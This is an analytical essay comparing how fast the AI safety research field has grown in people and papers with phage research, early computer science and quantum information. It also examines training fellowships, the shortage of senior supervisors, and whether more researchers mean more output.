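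According to the same post, one meeting in China had about 140 Chinese participants in 2013 and another had 400 in 2020. That is growth of 16% a year, or a doubling every 4.6 years. This rate probably overstates growth elsewhere, because Scheidsteger and colleagues found that China's share of quantum technology papers was 1.7 times its share of all papers.

### Jobs in the quantum industry

Studies of the quantum workforce often focus on what skills companies need rather than how many people they employ. *Resource Letter QIE-1* (2026), a guide to research on quantum education, lists several such studies, including one based on interviews with managers and employees at 21 companies. *Categorization of Roles in the Quantum Industry* (Piña, El-Adawy and colleagues, 2025) sorts the industry's jobs into types, which is necessary for counting them consistently.

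*The Quantum Technology Job Market* (2025) has a larger sample, but it is of 3,641 job advertisements. An advertisement shows that an employer wanted someone, not that anyone took the job. A company may advertise one post several times or fill several posts with one advertisement, and it doesn't need to advertise the jobs of people who stay. The number of advertisements can rise because the industry is growing, staff are leaving or suitable people are scarce.

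Estimates of the field's size and growth also depend on which jobs at a quantum company count as quantum jobs. *The Quantum Technology Job Market* describes a range from specialists who develop new devices or theory to engineers with no quantum background, who work in electronics, software or sales. Openings for such engineers are increasing. Counting everyone would make the field look larger than its research community, and faster-growing as companies turn research into products. ACM's membership became a poor measure of computer science research for the same reason.

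### How far the field resembles AI safety

Of the three older fields, quantum information is the most like technical AI safety. Phage research was experimental from the start, and early computer science developed alongside a large workforce of programmers. In quantum computing, as in AI safety, a small number of people began by reasoning about machines that did not exist yet. More than ten years after Shor's algorithm, *Theory Like Software* was still describing computers with four or five qubits. Theory was less dominant in the rest of the field. According to Scheidsteger and colleagues, there were few papers before 1990, and many of them were about measuring and controlling single particles.

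Quantum information science and AI safety also both recruited from older disciplines. About 85% of the articles Seskir and Aydinoglu studied are in physics or optics, and seven of the ten journals with the most articles are physics journals. Many AI safety researchers came from machine learning and still publish at its conferences.

Companies became important later. Among German papers on quantum technology, the share with a co-author from a company rose from 2.3% in 2000–2011 to 4.3% in 2012–2018, close to the average for all subjects. At QIP in 2020, about one participant in seven came from industry. Companies became important earlier in the development of AI safety, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI already employed safety researchers in 2016.

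Quantum information and AI safety are less alike in why companies hire. A company that builds quantum computers needs quantum specialists to make its product, so their numbers tend to rise with investment in the industry. An AI company can expand its research and sales without adding safety staff, so rapid growth in the AI industry does not guarantee similar growth in safety jobs.

Newcomers to quantum information also face different barriers from newcomers to AI safety. *The USRA Feynman Quantum Academy* cites an interview study in which most of the industry professionals said that employees usually still needed a doctorate. Much of the experimental work needs a laboratory that can control single particles. A machine learning researcher who moves into AI safety can run experiments on existing models, so AI safety can grow quickly as long as someone pays for the jobs.

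Governments put far more money into the later growth of quantum information than they have into AI safety. Philanthropists and AI companies have paid for much of AI safety's growth, so if a few funders changed their minds, it could be affected more than a field supported by national programmes and university departments.

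## Has AI safety grown faster than these fields did at the same size?

Technical AI safety took between six and ten years to grow from about 50 people to 500, and phage research probably took at least twelve. The number of people with computer science doctorates grew from about 50 to 500 in about four years, but that count leaves out everyone who had entered the field from other subjects. Nobody has counted the people in early quantum information, but the number of papers in that field grew at a slower rate than the number of AI safety papers has.

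### Why compare fields at the same size?

Comparing two fields over the same decade favours the smaller one. From 2016 to 2025, the number of quantum physics papers on arXiv grew 12% a year, less than half the rate of AI safety's staff. But in 2016 AI safety had perhaps 20 to 40 researchers, while arXiv listed 560 quantum physics papers in October alone. Comparing peak rates has the same problem, because fields usually grow fastest when they are tiny. Phage research's highest growth rate, 45% a year, came from adding nine people.

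*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) gives some support for comparing fields by size. It covers nine fields, including string theory and nanotechnology, whose growth over calendar time looked very different. When Bettencourt and Kaiser plotted co-authorship links against the number of authors, each field followed a simple curve. In each field, most authors eventually joined one connected network.

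However, the fields joined up at very different sizes. H5N1 bird flu research had 18 authors at that point, quantum computing had 171 and sustainability science had 6,285. Five of the nine fields joined up at between 50 and 500 authors. So two fields of 50 people may be at different stages, with one already a community and the other made up of people who don't know each other. Comparing fields at the same size removes the arithmetical advantage that small fields have in growth rates, but it doesn't remove this difference.

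Growing from 50 to 500 takes 3.3 doublings. Few counts fall exactly on either number, so the dates have to come from interpolation. If a field had A people in year a and B people in year b, and grew at a constant rate in between, it reached N people in year

a + (b − a) × ln(N/A) / ln(B/A)

### The dates for AI safety

McAleese counted 277 technical FTEs in 2022 and 604 in September 2025, so the field passed 500 around the start of 2025. It is harder to date when the field reached 50, but the private spreadsheet of September 2018 had 45 to 50 full-time researchers once MIRI's staff are added. On these figures, the field grew tenfold in a little over six years, doubling every 1.9 years.

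That is probably too fast, because McAleese included more kinds of people than the spreadsheet did. Todd's counts rose 3.33-fold from 2017 to 2022. If the workforce as McAleese defined it grew at the same rate, McAleese's 277 would correspond to about 83 people in 2017 and 50 in 2015, and the rise to 500 would have taken nine or ten years. This is probably too slow, since someone who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people researching existential risk from AI.

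Under a wider definition that includes governance, strategy and advocacy, the field had about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, so it passed 500 in 2023. If "a few dozen" in 2017 means that it reached 50 between 2016 and 2018, growing from 50 to 500 took five to seven years. Extrapolating back from the 2022 figure at Todd's growth rate gives about nine years instead.

The number of papers grew faster. At the three leading machine learning conferences, papers on the safety of advanced AI rose from 50 to 500 a year in 2.4 years. The same increase took 3.4 years across the larger set of ten conferences.

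The broadest literature was already far past 500 papers a year when ETO began counting it, so it has to be compared over a different size range. ETO found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, with annual output growing by 315%. If growth was steady, that means roughly 2,200 articles in 2017 and 9,100 in 2022.

### The dates for the older fields

Phage research had 11 known researchers in summer 1945 and perhaps 100 in May 1958, so it reached 50 in about 1954. The date it reached 500 has to be estimated from attendance at the field's annual meetings. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *CSHL AR 1969* (1969) records that fewer than 100 people came to these meetings until a few years earlier. By 1969 they filled a 280-seat hall, even though the laboratory had split the meeting in two, with one part on phages that kill their host at once and the other on phages that can lie dormant in it.

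If the two parts drew entirely different people, about 560 attended, and the field passed 500 around 1969, 14 or 15 years after it reached 50. If the same 280 people attended both, growth at that pace would have brought the field to 500 only in the mid-1970s, 21 years after it reached 50. But some phage researchers must have been absent. If half of them were, and the two parts drew different people, the field took just under 12 years to grow from 50 to 500.

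Molecular biology as a whole is harder to date. Cobb gives a figure of 272 scientists at the 1953 virus symposium, already well above 50, and there is no comparable later count. Attendance at Cold Spring Harbor can't be used as one because the laboratory was turning down 300 to 400 people a year by 1969.

The running total of American computer science doctorates since 1966 passed 50 in 1967 and 500 in late 1971. ACM had several hundred members almost from the start, so we can compare it with AI safety only at larger sizes. At its growth rate from 1948 to 1954, ACM would take 4.7 years to go from 400 members to 1,100, while the combined AI safety field took three years to grow by the same amount.

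Scheidsteger and colleagues' totals imply about 2,140 quantum technology papers before 2000, and they report that output doubled every two years in that period. Together, these figures give about 50 papers a year in 1991 or 1992 and 500 in 1998. The arXiv lists allow a rough check. If 40% of the quantum physics papers in October 1995 were on quantum information, as in later years, there were about 200 quantum information papers that year, compared with 160 on the interpolated curve. A separate count shows growth of 22% a year from 1991 to 2010. At that rate, the tenfold rise would have taken nearly 12 years.

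| What counts | Size range | Years taken | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | | | |
| AI safety, technical staff | 50 to 500 | 6 to 10 | Fair; the early counts are rough |
| AI safety, technical and non-technical | 50 to 500 | 5 to 9 | Poor at the start |
| Phage research | 50 to 500 | 12 to 21 | Poor; relies on meeting attendance |
| Molecular biology as a whole | – | No count | – |
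| Computer science, new doctorates only | 50 to 500 | 4 | Good count, but omits converts |
| Quantum information researchers | – | No count | – |
| AI safety, technical and non-technical | 400 to 1,100 | 3 | Fair |
| ACM members | 400 to 1,100 | 4.7 | Good count, but not all researchers |
| **Papers per year** | | | |
| AI safety, advanced AI only | 50 to 500 | 2.4 to 3.4 | Fair; a language model sorted them |
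| Quantum technology | 50 to 500 | 7 to 12 | Fair; partly inferred |
| AI safety in the broadest sense | 2,200 to 9,100 | 5 | Fair |
| Quantum physics on arXiv | 2,300 to 9,100 | 19 | Good count, but a wider subject |
| Molecular biology, computer science | – | No count | – |

### Which rankings survive a change of definition?

The number of AI safety papers has grown faster than the number of quantum papers under every definition tried here. Growth is at least twice as fast by the narrow count and nearly four times as fast by the broad one. A tenfold rise takes under five years even if we include papers that mention safety only as a side issue, compared with at least seven years for quantum technology.

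AI safety has also added people faster than phage research did. Even the slowest estimate for AI safety, ten years, is shorter than the fastest for phage research, twelve years, but a modest error in either could close the gap.

Whether AI safety grew faster than computer science depends on the measure. Computer science grew faster when measured by new doctorates, taking four years to grow tenfold compared with AI safety's six to ten, but slower when measured by ACM membership. The doctorate figure is also sensitive to researchers who came from other departments. If 300 of them were already doing computer science research in 1966, the field passed 500 people in 1969 and had probably passed 50 around the time of ACM's founding in 1947, so the tenfold rise took about 22 years. Using doctorates awarded each year instead of the running total gives about 20 years.

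### Earlier comparisons

No earlier study seems to compare AI safety's headcount with that of other fields at the same size, but two come close. Muehlhauser wrote *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) for Open Philanthropy, partly to learn how a field like AI safety might grow. He chose cases that resembled AI risk research in mid-2016 and had good histories to draw on.

Bioethics received the most thorough treatment. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up, and philanthropists paid for much of the early work. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, founded in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% did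 by 1984. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million from funders over about a decade played a major role in this change.

The other cases grew differently. Neoliberalism began with a meeting of 26 scholars and thinkers in 1938 and took about four decades to become the dominant economic outlook in the United States and Britain, with much help from wealthy backers. The environmental and animal advocacy movements relied mostly on many small donors. Muehlhauser computed no growth rates, and the staff of one new institute doesn't represent a whole field. The cases therefore help explain how fields grow, but they don't show how AI safety's growth ranks against theirs.

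Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied the timing, but not the headcount, of ten fields that aimed to develop a technology, including fusion power, RNA vaccines and quantum computing. For each, they estimated the years from the first deliberate work until the field was *self-sustaining*, meaning it could attract money and experts without relying on a particular small group. They judged that quantum computing had not reached this point in 1993, just before Shor's algorithm, but had by 1996, when US government agencies were organising workshops and asking for research proposals.

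Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, taking between five and 63 years, with a median of 18. AI safety does not look especially fast by this standard. McAleese's 2022 history of the field starts in 2000, and about 25 years later AI safety still depends heavily on a few philanthropists and companies.

### The missing failures

Phage research, computer science and quantum information are famous because they succeeded. A fair sample of young fields would also include some that stalled, and Muehlhauser describes two. *Cryonics*, freezing people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, had preserved only about 250 people after half a century. *Molecular nanotechnology*, the proposal to build machines that assemble objects atom by atom, attracted little money or scientific interest.

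Muehlhauser suspects that both fields hurt themselves by seeking public attention before they had done much technical work and by disparaging scientists in neighboring fields, who then kept them out. But he acknowledges that doubts about whether either technology could work may fully explain their slow growth.

Leaving out fields that grew slowly and failed makes the usual pace look faster than it is. Snodin and Kinniment's median of 18 years to become self-sustaining covers only the eight fields that did. The other two, one of which was molecular nanotechnology under another name, had gone 31 and 40 years without becoming self-sustaining. Including them raises the median to 22.5 years, however long they eventually take, because both are already in the slower half of the list. This suggests that adding slow failures would make AI safety look faster relative to other fields.

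Some research topics that fail also grow extremely fast, though. *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature* (Ackermann, 2006) counted publications on polywater, a supposed new form of water, and cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion could happen at room temperature.

| Polywater | Publications | Cold fusion | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 20 | 1989 | 246 |
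| 1970 | 132 | 1990 | 320 |
| 1972 | 56 | 1992 | 96 |
| 1974 | 5 | 2001 | 20 |

Polywater's output rose 6.6-fold in two years, and papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by a similar factor, 7.7, from 2022 to 2024. Ackermann lists a rapid influx of researchers as one sign of a failed field, but compared failed fields with scientific literature in general, not with fast-growing fields that lasted. We therefore can't use a rapid influx to distinguish failure from success while a field is still growing. AI safety's papers have already risen for longer than either of these booms lasted, which is mildly reassuring, but we can infer very little from the speed of that rise about whether the field will last.

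AI safety is also a selected case, because few people would compare its growth with molecular biology's if it still had a dozen researchers.

### Boundaries drawn in hindsight

Once a field is established, historians often trace it back to earlier work, which lowers its average growth rate. Bettencourt and Kaiser start quantum computing in 1967, long before it was a recognised subject, and count 7,518 authors by 2005. Growth averages 26% a year if the first author is counted in 1967, but 47% if the first author is Feynman in 1982. AI safety is too young to have had many historians, so its early members are easier to leave out, and the comparison may overstate its relative growth.

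Measuring growth from the point when a field had 50 people removes much of this problem, because it leaves out the years when only a handful of pioneers worked in the field. For phage research, raising the 1945 count from 11 to 20 changes the date when the field reached 50 by only about a year and a half. This method helps much less for computer science, where there is dispute over whether to count hundreds of people.

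McAleese's 2025 model also overestimates the field's size in the early years, but its estimates still rise from 50 in about 2015 to 500 in late 2023 or early 2024. That is about eight or nine years, within the range of six to ten.

### Growth in the rest of science

A field can grow partly because science as a whole is growing. To remove this effect, one can subtract the background growth rate b from the field's own rate g, using logarithms:

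relative growth = ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + b)

The world's scientific literature has grown about 5.1% a year since 1952, which covers nearly all of the period compared here for both phage research and AI safety. With that rate subtracted from each field's growth, AI safety's tenfold rise takes 7 to 13 years and phage research's takes 16 to 38. The correction widens the gap because 5% is a larger part of a slow growth rate than of a fast one.

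The result is quite different if AI safety is compared with AI research, whose conference papers grew 29% a year from 2019 to 2025. The number of safety staff rose tenfold in six to ten years, or 26% to 47% a year, so it may have grown faster than the rest of AI research or slightly slower. Quantum information, by contrast, grew about 20 times as much as the whole Web of Science database from 1991 to 2010.

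AI safety has therefore grown quickly by the standards of science, but much of that growth matches the growth of AI as a whole. The full growth rate is the right measure of how quickly people can build a research community, because it counts everyone who joined, but AI's growth needs to be subtracted to see whether safety is keeping up with AI.

### Recruits who are already trained

A machine learning researcher can move into AI safety without earning another doctorate, so the field could grow more easily than one that has to train people from scratch. Bettencourt and colleagues found something similar with carbon nanotubes. Many scientists were already working on related forms of carbon, so the best-fitting model started with about 500 people on the verge of publishing, compared with six or fewer in each of the other five fields.

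In their equations, shorter training also speeds up a field's growth. With the values for quantum computing, cutting the average time to a first paper from 2.4 years to six months would shorten the initial doubling time from 1.4 years to 0.6. An effect that large could easily explain why AI safety grew faster than phage research.

But all three older fields also recruited trained scientists from other subjects, and the phage course took only three weeks. The objection is strongest against the row for computer science doctorates, which counts only newly trained people and still shows the fastest tenfold rise in headcount. The table can't be corrected for the other fields, because nobody has measured well enough how many outsiders were ready to switch or how long they needed to become useful.

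## What limits the growth, and do more people mean more research?

Technical AI safety training programmes have many more applicants than places, and they are expanding quickly. Employers say the field mainly lacks experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers. Such a shortage would limit how fast the field can grow, and perhaps how much research each extra person adds.

### How many newcomers does the field need?

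If a field of N people grows at rate g while a share d of its staff leaves each year, then

entrants per year = N × (g + d)

With 600 people, 25% annual growth and 10% of people leaving each year, the field needs 600 × 0.35 = 210 entrants a year. Of these, 150 make the field larger and 60 replace people who left.

The 10% is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured how many people leave. One clue is that MATS, the best-known training programme, reported in 2026 that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. If all the alumni entered the field at first and 20% then left at a steady rate over two to three years, that rate was 7% to 11% a year.

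The headcounts support growth of about 17% to 41% a year, so the number of entrants needed could be well above or below 210:

| Annual growth | 5% leave each year | 10% leave | 20% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 132 | 162 | 222 |
| 25% | 180 | 210 | 270 |
| 41% | 276 | 306 | 366 |

If the field grows 25% a year, the number of entrants it needs each year will also rise, from 210 this year to about 640 five years from now.

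### How many people do the programmes train?

Many newcomers arrive through fellowships, where they spend a few months on a mentored research project. MATS had 98 fellows in one cohort (MATS, *Summer 2025*) and planned for 120 a year later (MATS, *Summer 2026*). It has since moved from two cohorts a year to three. Anthropic planned a pilot fellowship for 10 to 15 people, but took more than 200 fellows between early 2025 and autumn 2026.

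The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is larger but part-time. Kairos, which runs it, reported 309 participants on 80 projects in autumn 2025, and SPAR offered more than 130 projects the following spring.

| Programme | Intake | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 98 in summer 2025, 120 in summer 2026 | Full-time, 10 to 12 weeks |
| Anthropic Fellows | More than 200 since early 2025 | Four months |
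| SPAR | 309 in autumn 2025 | 5 to 20 hours a week for three months |

Counting SPAR participants as entrants would be a mistake. At 12.5 hours a week, the middle of the range, 309 people work about as many hours in three months as 24 full-time workers do in a year.

MATS and Anthropic alone could supply much of what the field needs. MATS reported 446 total fellows when it advertised its summer 2026 programme and 527 when it advertised the autumn one, which suggests a winter cohort of about 80. Adding the 120 summer fellows gives about 200 for 2026 before the autumn cohort. Anthropic's intake averages roughly 120 a year, so the two programmes together have about 320 places.

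Some people take more than one place, though. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, examined the profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine fellowships. Of these, 80 had done another fellowship beforehand and 72 did one afterwards, so the 647 people had filled about 800 places. Clay also found that around 80% were still working in AI safety, but based this on quick, subjective judgements and described it as directional. Applying both figures to the 320 places gives

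320 × (647 / 800) × 0.8 ≈ 207

That is almost exactly the 210 entrants in the example, but the match is a coincidence. Some of the fellows work on governance or biosecurity, which lowers the technical number, but the calculation also leaves out the autumn MATS cohort, people hired directly by employers, and several other programmes. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes including LASR Labs in London, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge and the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley.

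The 80% figure can't hold for all of the roughly 2,000 research fellows that Kairos and Constellation expect to complete training in 2026. McAleese counted 1,100 technical and non-technical staff in the field, so it would more than double in a year if 1,600 fellows took jobs there. Unless the field is much larger than that count, many of the 2,000 must be part-time participants, people doing a second fellowship or people who won't find a job in the field.

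Anthropic's hiring also suggests a larger field. Anthropic says that more than 35% of fellows from past cohorts later worked there full-time on AI safety. If that share applies to all 200 fellows, Anthropic has hired about 70 of them, compared with the 40 technical safety staff McAleese counted there in 2025.

### Applicants are not scarce

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to its own admissions analysis (MATS, 2026). Larkin cites an acceptance rate near 1.6% for the Anthropic programme, 3% to 10% for selective full-time programmes in general, and about 20% for part-time remote ones. People often apply to several programmes, so adding up the rejections would exaggerate the number of people turned away.

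Many of those people would never have become good researchers. But SPAR tells applicants that its mentors often have more strong candidates than places, and that the difference between an accepted and a rejected candidate can be small. In the MATS analysis, applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. This is partly because mentors rate only the people admitted, who are more alike than applicants as a whole. Still, it seems likely that programmes reject a fair number of people who would have done as well as some of those they accept.

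Money does not seem to be the main constraint on training either. In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million. It had doubled in size in six months and planned to double again in the next six.

### The shortage of supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They complained most about a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations with money to hire may still turn junior candidates away. These organisations prefer people who can choose a research problem and work on it without much help.

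Employers rely heavily on having worked with someone before, or on a recommendation from a researcher they trust, because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision. Fellowships help by letting a mentor observe a candidate for months. Some employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so they could assess four or five times as many people.

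In an alumni survey published by MATS, 123 respondents described how the programme had helped them: 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. This suggests that fellowships train people, but much of their value comes from showing employers whom to hire. Alumni chose whether to respond, and those who did were probably more successful than average.

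The interview study is useful but limited. MATS chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field and reported its impressions without saying how many interviewees held each view. It interviewed employers but not the people they rejected. MATS also runs a training programme and asked for donations in the same article, so it stands to gain from the conclusion that the field needs to do more to develop researchers. Some large organisations described a different obstacle, internal headcount limits that stopped them from hiring even when they had supervisors available.

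Mentors for short fellowships are evidently not that hard to find. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be MATS mentors and 57 took part. A year later there were 100 mentors, and the number of fellows per mentor had fallen from 1.7 to 1.2. However, a MATS mentor may spend only an hour a week with each fellow for one summer, while an employer takes on a new researcher for years. The shortage probably matters most in the move from the fellowship to a first permanent job. More than 80% of MATS fellows receive an extension of six to twelve months, which postpones that move.

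*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) collected the projects and mentors listed by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp to see which topics senior researchers thought were promising. A training place in these programmes usually begins with someone offering to supervise a project, so these lists are a rough measure of training capacity. They don't show how many people finish or find work afterwards.

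### How supervision limits the growth rate

Fast growth makes experienced people a smaller part of the field. If everyone is equally likely to leave, the share of staff who joined at least T years ago is

((1 − d) / (1 + g))^T

Suppose it takes four years in the field to become a good supervisor. If the field grows 25% a year and 10% of its staff leave each year, only 27% of the staff have been there that long. In a field of 600, about 160 experienced people would have to take on 210 newcomers a year, or 1.3 each. At 7% growth, Price's figure for science, half the staff would be experienced, and each experienced person would take on one newcomer every three years.

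The same formula gives the fastest growth that the field can sustain. If each experienced person can take on k newcomers a year, then at the limit

g + d = k × ((1 − d) / (1 + g))^T

The field can grow 21% a year when each supervisor's capacity, k, is 1, and about 33% when k is 2. Doubling capacity doesn't double the growth rate, because faster growth leaves the field with a smaller share of supervisors.

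These numbers are illustrative, and the limit is looser when recruits are already senior. Someone who has run a machine learning team may be able to supervise safety research within months. Larkin describes a newer MATS residency that pays up to 30 people a year to pursue their own research for six to 24 months. Residents have advisers but work largely independently, so the program adds researchers while using less scarce supervision.

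Companies could also worsen the shortage by hiring the people who train others, as they did in computer science around 1980. So far the effect in AI safety is mixed, since researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also mentor fellows from outside their companies.

### Does output rise with headcount?

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese argues that a field's output grows in proportion to the number of people in it. The argument uses *Lotka's law*, an empirical rule about how unevenly researchers publish:

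Y = C / X^n

Here Y is the number of authors who published X articles, C is the number who published exactly one, and n determines how quickly the numbers fall off. McAleese looked at six months of posts on the Alignment Forum and found that C = 80 and n = 2.3 fitted best. (McAleese also gives 80 as the total number of authors, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

| Posts per author | Authors | Posts in total |
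|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |

Adding up the last column for every value of X gives the forum's total output:

total posts = C × (1 + 1/2^(n−1) + 1/3^(n−1) + …)

Since C multiplies everything else, doubling C doubles the total. McAleese explains that a larger field has proportionally more authors at every level of productivity, and predicts that five times as many researchers would produce roughly five times as many posts or papers.

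The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on assuming that newcomers will write as much on average as existing authors. Total output is the number of authors multiplied by their average output, so under that assumption twice as many authors will write twice as much, however the output is distributed among them. Lotka's law describes how unequal authors' output is at one time. It can't be used to predict whether the next 80 authors will resemble the first 80.

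If newcomers are less productive (n = 3) and nobody writes more than 20 posts in six months, existing authors average 1.8 posts each and newcomers average 1.3. Doubling the number of authors then raises output by 73%.

McAleese adopted Lotka's law after a reader suggested it as more accurate than Price's law, which holds that half of a field's papers come from the square root of the number of its authors. Under Price's law, doubling the number of authors adds only 41% to the number who write half the papers. If each of those people wrote no more than before, total output would also rise by 41%. The answer depends heavily on which rule is used.

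Growth in conference papers can't settle the matter either, because most of it came from researchers outside the safety organisations.

### Output and progress

McAleese acknowledges that more papers do not necessarily mean faster progress. Extra people help most when a problem divides into parts they can work on separately. If half of a project has to happen in sequence, doubling the team shortens it by a quarter at best, and no number of people can cut the time by more than half. A programme with 130 separate projects shows that much of the field's work can go on in parallel. Deciding which problems matter and inventing a new approach to them are harder to divide up.

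Employers' current preferences may make this worse. The organisations MATS interviewed mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an existing research programme. MATS thinks that people who can set new research agendas may be worth more to the field. Most of the technical organisations expected to value such people more within two years. If new recruits mainly extend existing programmes, output could keep rising while the number of promising ideas grows slowly.

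A larger field should also contain more exceptional researchers, which matters if a few people make most of the important advances. But they may be harder to find, and fast growth leaves senior researchers less time for each newcomer. The best direct evidence on whether growth lowers the quality of newcomers is mildly reassuring. Across four MATS cohorts, mentors' average rating of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and they judged about 25% to 35% of fellows to be high quality, according to MATS's admissions analysis. However, mentors may adjust their standards to each cohort, and a good summer project is weak evidence of what someone will contribute over a career.

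The three-conference classification recommends putting more effort into the quality, relevance and long-term impact of existing researchers' work, instead of only adding researchers and papers. That seems sensible if good supervision is scarce, but the paper's data do not establish it. The paper did not score how much each study reduced the risk of catastrophe, because it found that language models judge this poorly and that human judges can disagree.

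AI tools are also changing how much one researcher can produce. The people MATS interviewed said senior engineers gain more from these tools than juniors, who often accept badly designed code.

### Would a few thousand people be enough?

A reader of McAleese's 2025 analysis compared its total of 1,100 people in AI safety with the workforce dealing with climate change. The United Kingdom had 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in 2023, and renewable energy employed 16.2 million people worldwide. These figures include people who build, install and maintain equipment, so they are a poor guide to how many researchers a problem needs.

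McAleese replied that the answer depends on the comparison. The Apollo programme took about 400,000 people, while Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone. McAleese listed several recent technical projects that seemed more similar to AI safety, and concluded that "a few thousand talented and focused people" can make progress on a major technical problem.

The staff figures for those projects came from ChatGPT with web search, so they need checking. Choosing successful projects is a bigger problem, because it leaves out efforts of the same size that failed. The conclusion is only that a few thousand people may be able to make progress on AI safety, but still not solve the most important problems before much more capable systems arrive.

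A reader accepted that a few thousand people might be enough, but argued that too few would be much worse than too many, and that the field could use its existing resources faster. Speed matters even if McAleese is right about the number, because if the technical workforce grew 25% a year from 604 people in September 2025, it would not reach 2,000 until early 2031 or 3,000 until late 2032.
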